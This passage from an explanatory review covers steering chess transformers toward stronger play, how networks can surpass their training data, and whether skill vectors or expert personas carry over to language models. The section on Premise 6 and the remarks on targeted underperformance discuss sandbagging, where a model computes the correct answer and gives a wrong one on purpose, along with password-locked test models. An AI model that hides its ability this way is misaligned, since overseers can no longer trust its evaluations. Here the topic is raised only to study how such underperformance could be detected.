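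| 1400–1599 | 62.1 | 62.9 | 69.8 | 87.0 |
| 1600–1799 | 77.9 | 78.1 | 81.9 | 88.3 |
| 1800–1999 | 89.4 | 89.4 | 90.7 | 91.2 |

The way the researchers chose the positions largely determines the unedited column. Maia-2 always blunders in the category below 1100, so the 14.4 per cent must come entirely from the category just above it. In the highest category, which the table omits, accuracy is 100 per cent by construction. Taking that as full accuracy, the retrained layers recovered

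R = (82.8 − 14.4) / (100 − 14.4) ≈ 0.80

of the gap in the lowest band. The moves also improved by other measures. At ratings where Maia-2 had originally chosen wrongly, the share of blunders fell from 52.5 to 8.0 per cent.

The retrained layers were trained on activations from every rating, so they might have learned special corrections for the low-rated ones. To test this, the researchers trained another set of layers using only activations from the highest category. These layers still reached 80.0 per cent in the lowest band and were within 2.9 points of the first set in every band. This result is the study's best evidence that low-rated activations contain most of the information needed to find the right move.

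Even so, part of the gain may come from a habit of responding to the concept whenever it appears. A layer for attacked queens is trained and tested only on positions where dealing with the attack is correct, so it could score well by learning to always save an attacked queen, even when checkmate is available. Testing the layers on positions where the right move ignores the concept would show how much of the gain depends on this habit.

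### Why each output layer helps with only one concept

The researchers next tested each retrained layer on positions selected for the other concepts. On average, these layers did worse than the unedited network in every band from 1200 upwards. Training a layer on one concept had therefore not improved play in general.

This is some evidence against a single all-purpose skill direction. Suppose a low rating shifted the final activations by the same vector d in every position:

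z(low) = z(high) − d

The output layer computes its move scores as Wz + b, where W is a table of weights and b a list of constants. It follows that

W · z(high) + b = W · z(low) + (b + W · d)

Changing b to b + W · d would then restore high-rated play in every position, whatever the concept. The retraining could change b, so it could have produced this correction. If it had, a layer trained on one concept would have helped with all the others.

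The evidence is weaker than this argument suggests, because nothing in training particularly favoured the general correction. A concept needed only 500 suitable positions to be included, and a layer trained on such a narrow set can do well by favouring one type of move. The argument also applies only to the final activations. Karvonen added his vector in earlier layers, and the rest of the network can turn the same vector into different moves on different boards.

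A more direct test would be to average the difference between high-rated and low-rated activations over many positions, add the result to the low-rated activations, and count the best moves played for each concept. Maia-2 suits this test because researchers can change the rating while keeping everything else the same. *Playing Dumb* does not include such a test, so a general skill vector may still exist in Maia-2. Karvonen's vector recovered about half of the strength his networks had lost, which would be consistent with a general direction providing part of the correction and the rest depending on the position.

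### Steering features tied to a concept

The researchers also tried steering Maia-2 without retraining it. They trained a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks an activation vector down into many features (here 16,384), only a few of which are active at once. For each concept, they found the features that best separated positions with the concept from positions without it, multiplied the strongest of these by a factor between 2 and 20, and put the altered activation back into the second transformer block. They used training positions to choose how many features to multiply and by what factor.

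This raised best-move accuracy in the lowest band from 14.4 to 42.7 per cent, closing about a third of the gap, while random features raised it only to 16.3 per cent. The probes' accuracy changed by an average of only 0.86 percentage points. The edit made the network act on the attack without making the attack much easier to read from its activations.

Unlike a skill vector, this method requires information about the position. A program must detect that the queen is in danger and then amplify the features for that danger. *Playing Dumb* therefore supports the idea that a network can have chess knowledge it is not using, but gives less support to the idea that one fixed vector can make the network use all of it.

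The researchers limit their conclusions in several ways. They chose positions where the rating makes a large difference, so the accuracy of 82.8 per cent does not directly measure strength over a whole game. The concepts concern only the current board and leave out planning several moves ahead. The retraining targets come from Maia-2's own play at its highest rating, so the experiment can recover that play but cannot show any greater ability. The researchers also cannot tell from the edits where the rating normally has its effect, because the output layer receives no rating of its own. They do not claim that language models work in the same way, or that a weak answer from one is a sign of deliberate concealment.

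### When a higher rating is not enough

Maia-2's highest category starts at 2000, well below the level of the best human players. Allie, a chess transformer with 355 million weights, accepts ratings up to 3000. As Zhang, Jacob and colleagues (2024), in *Human-Aligned Chess with a Bit of Search*, describe, Allie learns one vector for a rating of 500 and another for 3000, and mixes them for the ratings in between. For a rating k, the input is

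e(k) = e(weak) + ((k − 500) / 2500) · (e(strong) − e(weak))

Allie represents a player rated 2500 with a mix of 20 per cent of the weak vector and 80 per cent of the strong one. The difference between the two vectors, e(strong) − e(weak), works as a skill vector at the input. Allie learns this vector during training, while Karvonen computed his from the activations after training.

The newer Maia-3 uses the same method with end points of 0 and 5000. No human has a rating near 5000, so the top of that scale is an extrapolation, and entering 5000 does not guarantee play at that level. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) reports that the largest version of Maia-3 predicts 57.1 per cent of human moves, compared with 55.7 per cent for Allie without search and 52.0 per cent for Maia-2 on the same test. In its *Maia-2* repository, CSSLab, the Toronto lab behind both models, now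 recommends Maia-3 for new projects.

Allie's games against people show how large the shortfall can be. When the researchers set its rating input to 2500, a grandmaster's level, and had it always play the move to which it gave the highest probability, it could not play at that level. Its results against opponents rated about 2500 corresponded to a rating of only 2260.

Adding search closed the gap. A version of Allie that looked ahead through possible continuations, and searched longer in positions where it predicted a human would think longer, performed at 2528 against the same level of opposition. A version that searched the same amount in every position reached 2318. The search relied on Allie's own predictions of good moves and likely winners, learned entirely from human games. Whether a network lacks an ability can therefore depend on how much computation it gets. Allie did not play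 at grandmaster strength when it chose a move in one pass, but its knowledge was good enough to support that strength with search.

### Playing better than the training data

A network trained to predict human moves can become stronger than the humans it learned from. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained three chess transformers, one each on Lichess games between players rated no higher than 1000, 1300 and 1500. The networks trained on the two weaker groups reached about 1500, well above anyone in their training data. The network trained on players rated up to 1500 did not surpass them.

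The gain depended on temperature, which controls how the program picks a move from the network's probabilities. At a temperature of 1, the program picks each move with the probability the network assigns it. Near 0, it almost always picks the most probable move.

Zhang and colleagues prove that, under simple assumptions, a network cannot beat its best teacher at a temperature of 1. If it learns equally from k players who all face the same positions, its predictions are the average of theirs, and so is its expected score:

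R(network) = (1/k) · [R(player 1) + … + R(player k)]

A network that reproduces the average of several players' choices cannot do better on average than the best of them. Lowering the temperature can get round this limit by turning the average into something like a majority vote. Suppose five players face a position in which each finds the best move 40 per cent of the time and otherwise makes a favourite mistake, different for each player. The network gives the best move a probability of 0.40 and each mistake a probability of 0.12. At a temperature of 1, it plays the best move 40 per cent of the time, as the players do. Near 0, it plays the best move almost every time. If all five players had the same favourite mistake, that mistake would have a probability of 0.60, and the network would play it almost every time at a temperature near 0.

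The players' errors therefore need to differ. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the third network failed to surpass its data because the errors in it were too similar. In common positions, players rated up to 1500 varied their moves less than the weaker players did, so there were fewer independent errors to cancel out. For the network trained on players rated up to 1000, lowering the temperature raised the estimated chance of winning by an average of only 2.15 percentage points per position, but by much more in a few positions, and avoiding an occasional blunder can decide a game.

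The researchers describe the effect as removing errors and say it is not evidence of new abstract reasoning. In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found the same effect in a language model trained on invented facts. With 100 simulated experts, each correct on only 20 per cent of the facts, the model answered more than 80 per cent correctly when it always gave its most probable answer. At a temperature of 1, its accuracy stayed close to that of a single expert.

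Abreu and colleagues describe two other ways to surpass the data. A model can rely on different experts for different questions, which works if experts write mostly about what they know. It can also combine facts that no single expert has together. For example, if one expert knows where a person was born and another knows who governs that town, a model that learned from both could say who governs the person's birthplace.

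### Separating error removal from steering

Their description of a model that learns from several experts also helps to separate steering from the effect of a low temperature. The model's prediction for a position x is a weighted average of the experts' predictions:

f(move | x) = Σ g(i | x) · f_i(move | x)

Here g(i | x) is the probability that expert i is the one facing position x. Giving the model a high rating as input increases the weight on strong players. If Karvonen's explanation of his result is right, a random opening shifts the weight towards weak players and the skill vector shifts it back. Lowering the temperature makes the most probable moves even more probable without changing the weights.

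At a temperature of 1, changing the weights can at best match the strongest available player in each position. Playing better than that requires removing errors, combining knowledge or adding search. Karvonen's results do not require play stronger than that in the training games, since his networks played below the average level of those games even with the skill vector added.

A steering vector could raise a win rate just by making the network more confident in moves it already preferred. Comparing the edited and unedited networks near a temperature of 0 rules this out, because greater confidence leaves the top move unchanged. The Maia-2 results also rule it out, because the researchers counted only the top-ranked move, so their edits must have changed which move came first.

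Steering can only bring out strength that a network gained in its original training. Frisoni, Molfetta and colleagues (2026) provide some evidence in *Mixture of Masters* on how much the training data matters. They further trained copies of the three networks from *Transcendence* and of Karvonen's larger network on the games of individual grandmasters. If the networks trained on weak players had already learned strong play but left it unused, the extra training might have brought all four to a similar level.

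After further training on grandmaster games, copies of Karvonen's network, whose original training data had no rating limit, scored close to 0.6 points per game against the weakest level of Stockfish. Copies of the other three networks scored less, though their scores rose with the rating limit of their original data. This suggests that the networks trained on weaker players lacked something they could not quickly learn from the grandmaster games. Frisoni and colleagues think that Karvonen's network had a richer internal model of the game. Illegal moves could also explain some of the difference. A single illegal move lost the game, so a network that lost track of the pieces would score badly even if it had learned good strategy.

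## The argument from chess to language models, premise by premise

The chess result suggests that a similar edit would work on large language models, but that inference rests on five premises:

1. A language model estimates how competent the writer of its context is.
2. That estimate lies along one direction in the activations, and the direction holds across subjects.
3. The model's ordinary setting lies below its best.
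4. Moving the activations along the direction changes whether answers are correct, as well as their style.
5. The edit leaves the model's other abilities intact.

If all five are true, adding a vector along that direction should improve a model's answers at little cost. Using the vector to expose sandbagging requires one more premise:

6. A model withholds ability through the same direction that makes it imitate low skill.

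If a premise is false, the analogy with chess fails, but steering might still work for some other reason. For example, a vector that made a model check its arithmetic could improve its answers even if the model had no estimate of anyone's competence.

### Premise 1: estimating the writer's competence

Karvonen's skill probe showed that chess comes close to satisfying premise 1. This is because a network can predict moves better if it represents how strong the players are.

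Ordinary text gives a language model a similar reason to match the quality of its prompt. According to the survey *AI Deception* (2023), a prompt that reads like a textbook may get a textbook-quality answer, and a question with typos and poor grammar may get a worse one, because text in general follows that pattern.

A model could also predict text well by tracking narrower features, such as spelling, formality or one kind of mistake, without combining them into an estimate of competence. In chess this matters less, because a game record contains little besides the moves. In prose, the polish of the writing doesn't establish whether the writer is right. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) asked six frontier models to match three short texts to three real authors. On the one item where a young author wrote formally, most models were confidently wrong. A single item is weak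 evidence, but it shows how a model can draw a false conclusion about a writer from style.

A good test of premise 1 would vary style and accuracy separately. Researchers could give a model formal texts full of errors and sloppily written but accurate texts, and see which feature affects how accurately it answers a new, unrelated question.

### A prompt full of mistakes

The counterpart of 20 random opening moves is a prompt full of mistakes. Suppose a model trained only to predict text reads a page with three solved mathematics problems, all wrong, followed by a fourth problem. Suppose also that skilled writers produce 80 per cent of such pages and solve each problem correctly with probability 0.95, while the other writers do so with probability 0.5. By Bayes' rule, the probability that a skilled writer made all three mistakes is

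P(skilled) = 0.8 · 0.05³ / (0.8 · 0.05³ + 0.2 · 0.5³) ≈ 0.004

An accurate predictor would then solve the fourth problem correctly with probability

0.004 · 0.95 + 0.996 · 0.5 ≈ 0.50

Without the earlier problems, this probability would be 0.86, and after three correct solutions it would be 0.93. The model can reproduce a skilled writer's solutions, but the preceding text leads it to predict an unskilled writer's. On this account, a skill vector would shift its predictions back towards those of a skilled writer.

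A drop in accuracy after such a prompt would not be enough to confirm the account, because several mechanisms could cause it. These mechanisms would differ in their other effects.

| Explanation | Prediction |
|---|---|
| Estimated competence | Mistakes of one kind also make unrelated kinds of mistake more likely |
| Copying | The model repeats the kind of mistake in the prompt and makes few others |
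| Agreement with the user | The model moves towards the particular wrong answer the user suggested |
| Unfamiliar input | Mistakes that are rare in the training data do the most damage |

Agreeing with the user can have a large effect on a model's accuracy. In *Check My Work?* (2025), a student's wrong suggestion lowered accuracy by up to 15 percentage points, and a correct one raised it by up to 14.7. Both extremes came from GPT-4.1-nano, and the effect was generally weaker in larger models. To rule out agreement with the user as an explanation, an experiment should put the mistakes in problems other than the one it tests.

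### Experiments with flawed code

*Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) comes closest to running this experiment. It tested Codex, an OpenAI model trained to continue computer code. The researchers wrote subtly wrong solutions to 30 programming problems and placed three of them before a new problem. Across 158 problems, Codex wrote worse code after flawed examples than after correct ones, and the gap grew with the size of the model. Telling Codex to write correct code even if the earlier code contained bugs helped only a little.

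The researchers doubt that unfamiliar input explains much of the effect, because they chose errors that are common on GitHub, such as counting one step too far. *Inverse Scaling* (2023) notes that larger models still wrote more correct code overall. It interprets the widening gap as imitation, since buggy code in the training data is likely to precede more buggy code. Karvonen found a similar pattern on random boards, where the larger network gained more from the skill vector. However, after three wrong solutions in a row, a model could also treat writing wrong solutions as the task, without estimating the programmer's skill. The experiment measured only the finished code, so it cannot distinguish between these explanations.

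Some other results with buggy code are weaker evidence for premise 1 than they first appear. *Large Language Models of Code Fail at Completing Code with Potential Bugs* (2023) reports that the share of problems solved at the first attempt fell from 41.1–54.9 per cent to 0.5–3.1 per cent when the unfinished program contained a potential bug. The model had to work around the bug, and it may have lacked the ability to do so.

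Guo, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bug Replicators*, had seven models complete lines of code that had once contained a bug. GPT-4 was correct on 12.27 per cent of them, compared with 29.85 per cent of normal lines. This gap may exist because lines that a human programmer once got wrong are harder. On average, 44.44 per cent of the models' bugs were identical to the historical ones, which suggests memorisation. In *Model See, Model Do?* (2026), code models produced buggy versions more often than fixed ones, especially when their training data contained only the buggy version, which also suggests memorisation.

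More recent evidence comes from coding agents, which are language models that can read files, edit them and run programs. In *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases*, Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) asked agents to fill in missing code in real C and C++ projects. Each project came in two versions, which differed only in whether similar code elsewhere was secure. The share of secure solutions was on average 35.4 percentage points lower in the insecure version. It fell for all five models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. GPT-5.6 Sol had the largest drop, from 91 to 42 per cent. Flawed surrounding code therefore still affects the output of current models that have had extensive training as assistants.

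A second experiment by Sun and colleagues helps distinguish copying from estimated competence. Agents wrote a new web application next to existing ones with security flaws. All three agents tested wrote less secure code when the new application could have the same kinds of flaw. When it could not, its security changed little and in no consistent direction. An agent that had lowered its estimate of the programmers' general competence should have made other kinds of mistake too, so the result favours copying.

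This result does not rule out an estimate of competence, because the existing applications passed all their functional tests and may have looked like good work with one specific weakness. Even relevant flaws lowered security by only 3.4 points on average when the agents had no instructions about existing code. In the tests of unrelated flaws, the agents had instructions to follow the existing style, which makes an effect easier to see, but a small effect could still have gone unnoticed.

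The agents often failed to apply knowledge they had. When asked to review their own insecure C and C++ code, three of them identified the flaw in 69.9 per cent of cases on average. Similarly, Maia-2's activations still showed a threat to a piece when its chosen move ignored the threat. Reviewing code is easier than writing it securely, though, and asking the agents to look for bugs gave them a hint.

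### Probes for a user's education

In *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024) looked for an estimate of the user inside a language model. They trained linear probes on Llama 2 13B Chat with 4,500 synthetic conversations, in which a language model played users with one of three levels of education. The best probe identified the level in 96 per cent of new conversations. Adding a related probe's direction to layers 20 to 29 also changed the model's answers. GPT-4 correctly identified the answer steered towards a college-educated user for all 30 test questions.

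*How High Is 0.6?* (Garg, 2026) shows that the probe's accuracy is weak evidence that the model internally estimates the user's education. A simple classifier that used only words and short strings of letters, with no language model, reached 97 per cent on the same data. The role-played users' wording revealed their education, so a probe could succeed by detecting traces of that wording. Garg notes that the model may still have an estimate of its user, but showing this would require conversations whose wording does not reveal the answer.

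Chen and colleagues argue that their probes pick up more than the raw text because accuracy generally rises in later layers. Karvonen's skill probes also became more accurate in later layers of networks with random weights, so this rise is not strong evidence. Chen and colleagues' study with real users is also inconclusive. After six turns of conversation, the probes were right 78 per cent of the time on average for age, gender and education. But all 19 participants had a college degree or higher, so a program that always answered "college" would have been right about education every time.

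Even a perfect probe for the user's education would not be enough to establish premise 1, because a model could recognise that the user is a novice and still reply as an expert. Maia-2 similarly takes separate ratings for the player to move and the opponent. An edit meant to improve answers would need to change the model's estimate of the assistant's competence.

Experiments that tell the model the user's level of education have had mixed results. *AI Deception* describes a 2022 experiment by Perez and colleagues in which accuracy fell when a biography presented the user as very uneducated. *A Looming Replication Crisis in Evaluating Behavior in Language Models?* (2024) tested the same idea on other models and found no significant difference. *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users* (2024) varied education, English proficiency and country of origin across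 three models, and found that underperformance disproportionately affected vulnerable users. This literature often calls the effect sandbagging, although a model could produce it through imitation, without deliberately withholding ability.

### Premise 2: one direction across many subjects

Chess nearly satisfies premise 2 because it is one game with one rating scale, and Karvonen's single vector improved results over whole games. Even in chess, the output layers that *Playing Dumb* retrained on one concept did not help with others. A person can be an expert in tax law and a beginner in chemistry, and no common rating covers both. A language model might therefore have a separate direction for each subject, or none simple enough to add as a vector.

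The lack of a shared label also makes a general direction hard to find. Karvonen could sort games by the players' ratings, but *Clarify User Expertise* (2026) reports that little open data labels a user's expertise on a particular question. The paper instead measured whether a model gave the same estimate when shown the same question several times, though a stable estimate can still be wrong.

Research on truth directions offers a partial parallel. Marks and Tegmark trained linear probes to separate true statements from false ones, and Garg compared their published results with those of classifiers that saw only the wording. In two Llama 2 models, probes trained on statements that one number is larger or smaller than another reached 97 per cent accuracy on statements about Spanish–English translations, while the wording classifiers reached 49 per cent. But when the training data contained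 only "larger than" statements, accuracy on "smaller than" statements fell to 55 per cent in the 70-billion-parameter model and to 7 per cent in the 13-billion-parameter one, where the probe labelled almost every statement the wrong way round.

A direction can therefore work across very different subjects, but one derived from a poorly chosen contrast can fail even on a closely related task. A statement's truth is also a different property from its writer's competence, so these results show only that premise 2 is plausible.

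To test the premise directly, researchers could build a competence vector from several subjects, leaving one out, and add the vector while the model answers questions on the omitted subject. If the premise is true, the vector should work nearly as well as one built from the omitted subject, and better than vectors for general properties such as formality.

### Pretraining with quality tags

One way to give language a shared label is to begin each training document with a tag for its quality or source. At run time, the operator would put the "high quality" tag before the prompt. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* suggests this for code as future work. Maia-2 and Allie already do something similar in chess by taking ratings as input.

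Without a tag, the model averages over the levels of quality that fit its context, much as a chess network averages over the players who might be at the board. A tag specifies which level to predict. In the example with three wrong solutions, a tag that worked perfectly would raise the chance of a correct fourth solution from 0.50 to 0.95. The gain would probably be smaller in practice, because few training documents with a high-quality tag would contain three mistakes in a row, so the model would have little training in how to weigh the tag against the mistakes. Allie played well below the rating it received as input, which shows that a label does not guarantee the ability it names.

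Using the same tag for law and chemistry would also make the model more likely to represent quality the same way in both fields. Researchers could run the same text with a high tag and a low tag and subtract the activations, so that the resulting vector would not reflect differences in topic or length. The vector would still reflect the criteria used to assign the tags. If the tags depended on the publisher, for instance, the model might learn to sound like a respected source without becoming more accurate.

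Researchers could test this by training two models on the same documents, one with tags and one without, and omitting the tags from one subject. If accuracy on that subject rose when they set the tag to "high", that would support both the method and premise 2.

### Premise 3: room for improvement in trained assistants

The chess evidence for premise 3 comes mainly from games with random openings, since Karvonen's vector helped little from the normal starting position. Even without flawed examples, the language model Codex wrote significantly worse code than it was capable of. But Codex, like the chess networks, was trained only to continue whatever came before.

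Developers train current assistants further to give correct and helpful answers. This training may bring their ordinary performance close to their best, and may also weaken the link between prompt quality and answer quality. In *Lost in Translation* (2026), models given less fluent English mostly did not reproduce its errors, although their answers matched the prompt's organisation and vocabulary.

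Agents still have some room to improve in at least one area, secure coding. When Sun and colleagues' agents wrote web applications from scratch, a general reminder to follow good security practice substantially improved the results. The agents may have had security skills they were not using, or the reminder may have changed what they prioritized, since the original task did not ask for security.

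A test of premise 3 would compare a model's usual accuracy with the best it can reach on the same questions. To define what counts as reachable, the test could use the standard in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, which considers a model capable of a task if better prompting, a little further training or an edit to its internals can make it perform the task. The simplest way to try this is to tell the model that it is an expert.

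### Premise 4: correctness and style

In chess, a change of style alone would not raise the win rate. In a language model, a vector built from expert and novice writing would also capture vocabulary, length and confidence, so adding it might make a wrong answer sound more authoritative. The steering experiment by Chen and colleagues cannot rule this out, because the judge decided which user each answer suited and did not check whether the answer was correct.

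A suitable test would use questions whose answers a program can check, and compare the skill vector with a vector built from formal and informal texts of equal accuracy. Such questions cover only part of what people ask language models. Karvonen cautions that chess is a rule-based system without the ambiguity of natural language.

### Premise 5: side effects and long chains of reasoning

Karvonen checked that his edited networks still made legal moves, and making legal moves is much of what a chess network can do. A language model has many more abilities to lose, and a vector that improves its answers on law could damage its arithmetic. Testing premise 5 therefore requires a wide range of tasks that were not used to choose the vector or its scale.

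Long chains of reasoning could magnify the small side effects of an edit. A chess network predicts a move in a few characters, and its next prediction starts from a real position even if the last move was bad. A language model may write thousands of tokens before it answers, and each step can rely on an earlier mistake. If each of 100 steps is correct with probability 0.99 and the model never corrects an error, the whole chain is correct with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37. If an edit lowers the probability for each step to 0.98, the probability for the whole chain falls to about 0.13.

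Models can also correct themselves, so an edit that encouraged checking might help more on long problems than on short ones. But if premise 1 is true, a mistake in the model's own reasoning could lower its estimate of the writer's competence and lead to further mistakes. Researchers could distinguish these effects by measuring how much the same edit helps or hurts on problems that need different numbers of steps.

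### Premise 6: imitation and deliberate underperformance

Karvonen's experiment provides no direct evidence for premise 6, because his networks had no incentive to withhold ability. The premise is still plausible, because a simple way for a language model to score badly is to answer as a weak student would, and a skill vector might reverse that behavior.

But a model could also compute the correct answer and give a different one. A score well below the guessing rate suggests that it is doing this. Raising its estimate of the writer's competence might then make it better at avoiding the correct answers.

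Researchers could test premise 6 by telling a model to answer as a beginner and building a vector from the difference between its activations under that instruction and its normal activations. They would then add the vector to a password-locked copy of the model. If prompted and password-locked underperformance use the same direction, the vector should recover about as much of the performance gap as one built from the locked model. The result might depend on how the model learned to underperform, so the test would need several kinds of model organism.

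## Telling a language model that it is an expert

A user who writes "You are an experienced cardiologist" before a medical question hopes the reply will draw on everything the model has learned about the heart. This kind of prompt, called an expert persona, is the closest everyday equivalent of Karvonen's skill vector, because both are meant to shift a model's predictions towards those of a more able person.

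### How a persona differs from a skill vector

Karvonen could add his vector at a chosen layer, double it or reverse its sign, but a persona affects the activations only through the model's interpretation of the words. "You are an experienced cardiologist" might raise the model's estimate of how much the writer knows, but it might also lead the model to use medical vocabulary or to infer that the user wants a long, cautious answer. An experimenter can't be sure that any wording will have only the first effect.

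A persona also has to compete with the rest of the prompt. In the earlier example of a page with three wrong solutions, the odds that a skilled writer produced it were 0.004 to 1. Suppose that a persona is ten times as likely to appear above a skilled writer's work as above an unskilled writer's. It then multiplies the odds by ten:

After three mistakes: 0.004 · 10 = 0.04, so P(correct) ≈ 0.52

With no earlier solutions: 4 · 10 = 40, so P(correct) ≈ 0.94

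Without the persona, these probabilities are 0.50 and 0.86. On this account, a persona helps a model least when the model is performing furthest below its best. Karvonen's vector showed the opposite pattern, producing its largest gains after random openings.

The calculation treats a persona only as evidence about the writer. Developers also train assistants to follow instructions, so a persona may influence the model more than it would as evidence alone. But that training may have taught the model to sound like an expert without making its answers more accurate.

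*Principled Personas* (2025) sets a modest standard for these prompts. A persona with expertise in the subject of the task should do at least as well as no persona:

accuracy(expert persona) − accuracy(no persona) ≥ 0

The paper also argues that a good model should be competent without being told to act as an expert. A difference of zero could therefore mean that the model was already using its ability, or that it had unused ability that the persona didn't bring out.

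### Accuracy on factual questions

Zheng, Pei and colleagues (2023) ran the largest early test in *When "A Helpful Assistant" Is Not Really Helpful*. They wrote 162 personas, of which 112 were occupations and the rest mostly relationships such as mother or friend. They tested the personas on 2,410 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a widely used test of knowledge in subjects such as law, medicine and mathematics. A later version of the paper covers nine models from the Flan-T5, Llama 3, Mistral and Qwen2.5 families.

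Compared with asking the question alone, most personas had no significant effect on accuracy, some lowered it, and none significantly raised it. Personas that matched the subject of the question did slightly better than the others. "You are talking to a lawyer" also worked slightly better than "You are a lawyer", which is hard to explain if personas work by raising the model's estimate of its own expertise.

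Accuracy did rise substantially when Zheng and colleagues took the best persona for each question after seeing the results. A gain of this kind can arise by chance. If a model had a 5 per cent chance of answering a question correctly under each of 162 personas, and the chances were independent, at least one persona would succeed with probability

1 − 0.95¹⁶² ≈ 0.9998

A useful method would have to pick the right persona in advance. Zheng and colleagues tried several methods, including trained classifiers, but these often did no better than choosing at random.

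*Playing Pretend*, a 2025 report from a group at the Wharton School, concludes that expert personas don't improve factual accuracy. *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution* (Ji, Lee and colleagues, 2026) cites it among several studies in which persona effects on accuracy were small, varied between questions or were hard to predict.

*Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy* (Hu, Rostami and Thomason, 2026) found a clearer loss. It tested expert personas of three lengths on MMLU. Accuracy was 71.6 per cent without a persona, 68.0 per cent with the shortest and 66.3 per cent with the longest, and it fell in all four subject groups. Hu and colleagues suggest that a persona puts the model into an instruction-following mode, which interferes with recalling facts.

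They also compared the matched expert with the average of all twelve personas, which included a critic and a safety monitor. This comparison is roughly the prompting equivalent of a random-direction control for steering vectors. The table gives MMLU accuracy in per cent.

| Model | No persona | Average of 12 personas | Matched expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 71.7 | 66.9 | 69.0 |
| Mistral-7B | 59.8 | 58.4 | 58.4 |
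| Llama-3.1-8B | 68.4 | 49.1 | 46.3 |
| R1-Llama-8B | 53.1 | 49.5 | 50.5 |
| R1-Qwen-7B | 52.6 | 35.1 | 34.4 |

The matched expert lowered accuracy in all five models, but the average persona lowered it about as much. Most of the loss therefore seems to come from adding any persona. Expertise changed accuracy by at most 3 points, up in some models and down in others.

The two largest drops probably overstate how much knowledge became unavailable. On social science questions, Llama's accuracy fell from 77.3 to 21.8 per cent with the matched expert prompt. That is below the 25 per cent expected from guessing, so some of the fall may come from answers that the scoring program could not read. Llama also lost 4.4 points when Hu and colleagues simply removed its default system prompt, the standing instructions that precede a conversation. Qwen and Mistral, where neither problem is apparent, lost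 between 1 and 3 points.

Hu and colleagues tested only models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, much smaller than today's leading systems. Zheng and colleagues tested models of up to about 70 billion and found no sign that size made personas more useful. Qwen2.5 was insensitive to all 162 personas at both 7 and 72 billion parameters, and the number of personas that lowered accuracy was higher for the larger Llama 3 model than for the smaller one.

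### The early gains in reasoning

Some of the first studies of personas were more encouraging. *Better Zero-Shot Reasoning with Role-Play Prompting*, by Kong and colleagues, reported gains on reasoning problems solved without worked examples. In 2023, Xu and colleagues reported improvements with ExpertPrompting, which has a language model write a detailed description of a suitable expert. These results are compatible with those of Zheng and colleagues, because a persona could help a model work through a problem without helping it recall a fact. A role that prompts a model to explain its steps might help in the same way as "Let's think step by step", a phrase known to improve answers to many kinds of questions.

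Hu and colleagues generated their personas with ExpertPrompting, so their results are a partial test of it on newer models. The method lowered MMLU accuracy in every model. On the reasoning questions of MT-Bench, where another language model grades answers from 1 to 10, the matched expert persona raised the scores of four models and lowered Mistral's from 8.55 to 7.00. Qwen's score rose from 7.30 to 7.70, but each score had an uncertainty of nearly half a point.

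The two R1 models are the closest in the study to current practice, because their developers trained them to write out long chains of reasoning. Nearly any persona raised their scores for reasoning, coding and science, whatever its field. R1-Llama's reasoning score rose from 5.35 to 6.24 with the average persona and to 6.35 with the matched expert. Hu and colleagues attribute the gain to the extra text, which they think triggers the models' learned reasoning habits. These results suggest that part of the early gain remains, but that little of it comes from expertise.

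A 2025 paper by Kim and colleagues, *Persona Is a Double-Edged Sword*, found that role-play prompts can damage reasoning. The researchers improved accuracy by generating one answer with a persona and one without, then choosing between them. This suggests that the persona helps on some questions, but a fair test would compare the method with choosing between two plain-prompt answers, since a second plain answer would also give the selector more to choose from.

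None of these reasoning tests used a leading model from 2026. Such models often reason at length by default, so a persona would add less to them if the early gains came from making models reason longer.

### Judged quality and style

Much of the disagreement about personas comes from failing to separate accuracy, judged quality and style. Accuracy is whether an answer matches a known answer. Judged quality is the rating a person or another model gives it. Style covers tone, vocabulary and length, and it can raise the rating without making the answer more accurate.

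On MT-Bench, Hu and colleagues' longest personas raised scores in five of eight categories: writing, role-play, reasoning, extracting information and science. The largest gain was 0.65 points. Scores fell by 0.65 in coding, 0.20 in the humanities and 0.10 in mathematics. The researchers conclude that personas help where an answer depends on format and tone, and hurt where it depends on recalled knowledge or strict logic. In one writing task, the persona led the model to add a subject line and a numbered list to its email, and the grade rose from 7 to 9. In a mathematics task, Mistral without a persona correctly gave 35/36 as the probability that two dice total at least 3. With a mathematician's persona, it miscounted the outcomes, and the grade fell from 9 to 1.5.

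This division is less consistent than the paper's summary suggests. In Mistral, the matched expert lowered the score in all eight categories, including writing and role-play, and the average fell from 8.74 to 7.16. In Qwen, the average hardly changed, from 7.56 to 7.53.

*When Does Persona Prompting Actually Help?* (Xiao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) graded separately the qualities that an overall grade combines. GPT-4o mini answered 1,140 open-ended questions with no role, with a simple expert role, or with one of 38 detailed roles chosen to fit the question. Claude Haiku 4.5 graded the answers from 1 to 5 without being told which prompt had produced them. The "selected role" column below shows results for the better of two methods of choosing the role, in which a language model picks from a shortlist.

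| Quality | No role | Simple expert | Selected role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 4.054 | 4.052 | 4.005 |
| Depth of expertise | 3.638 | 3.823 | 3.923 |
| Safety | 4.693 | 4.626 | 4.809 |
| Clarity | 4.896 | 4.716 | 4.550 |
| Average of all six grades | 4.390 | 4.373 | 4.382 |

With a role, answers became deeper but less clear, and the two changes nearly cancelled out in the average score. The accuracy grade was flat or slightly lower, but it was a judge's impression that the researchers did not check against known answers. On 850 requests for advice, answers with the selected role scored slightly higher than answers without a role, at 4.403 against 4.376. On 284 requests for an explanation, answers without a role scored higher, at 4.435 against 4.319. A worried patient may benefit from a specialist's caution, while someone asking how interest rates affect inflation mainly needs a clear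 answer.

Ji and colleagues tested newer models on tasks from real conversations in which users had assigned a role. They removed only the role from one copy of each request, then continued both versions for three to five turns with a simulated user. A program checked whether the answers obeyed explicit instructions, such as using no commas or ending with a given phrase. For the other measures, a Qwen model graded the answers against a checklist that didn't mention the role. The table shows how much the role changed scores, in percentage points of each scale, for five of the eight models.

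| Model | Expert depth | Procedure | Instructions followed |
|---|---|---|---|
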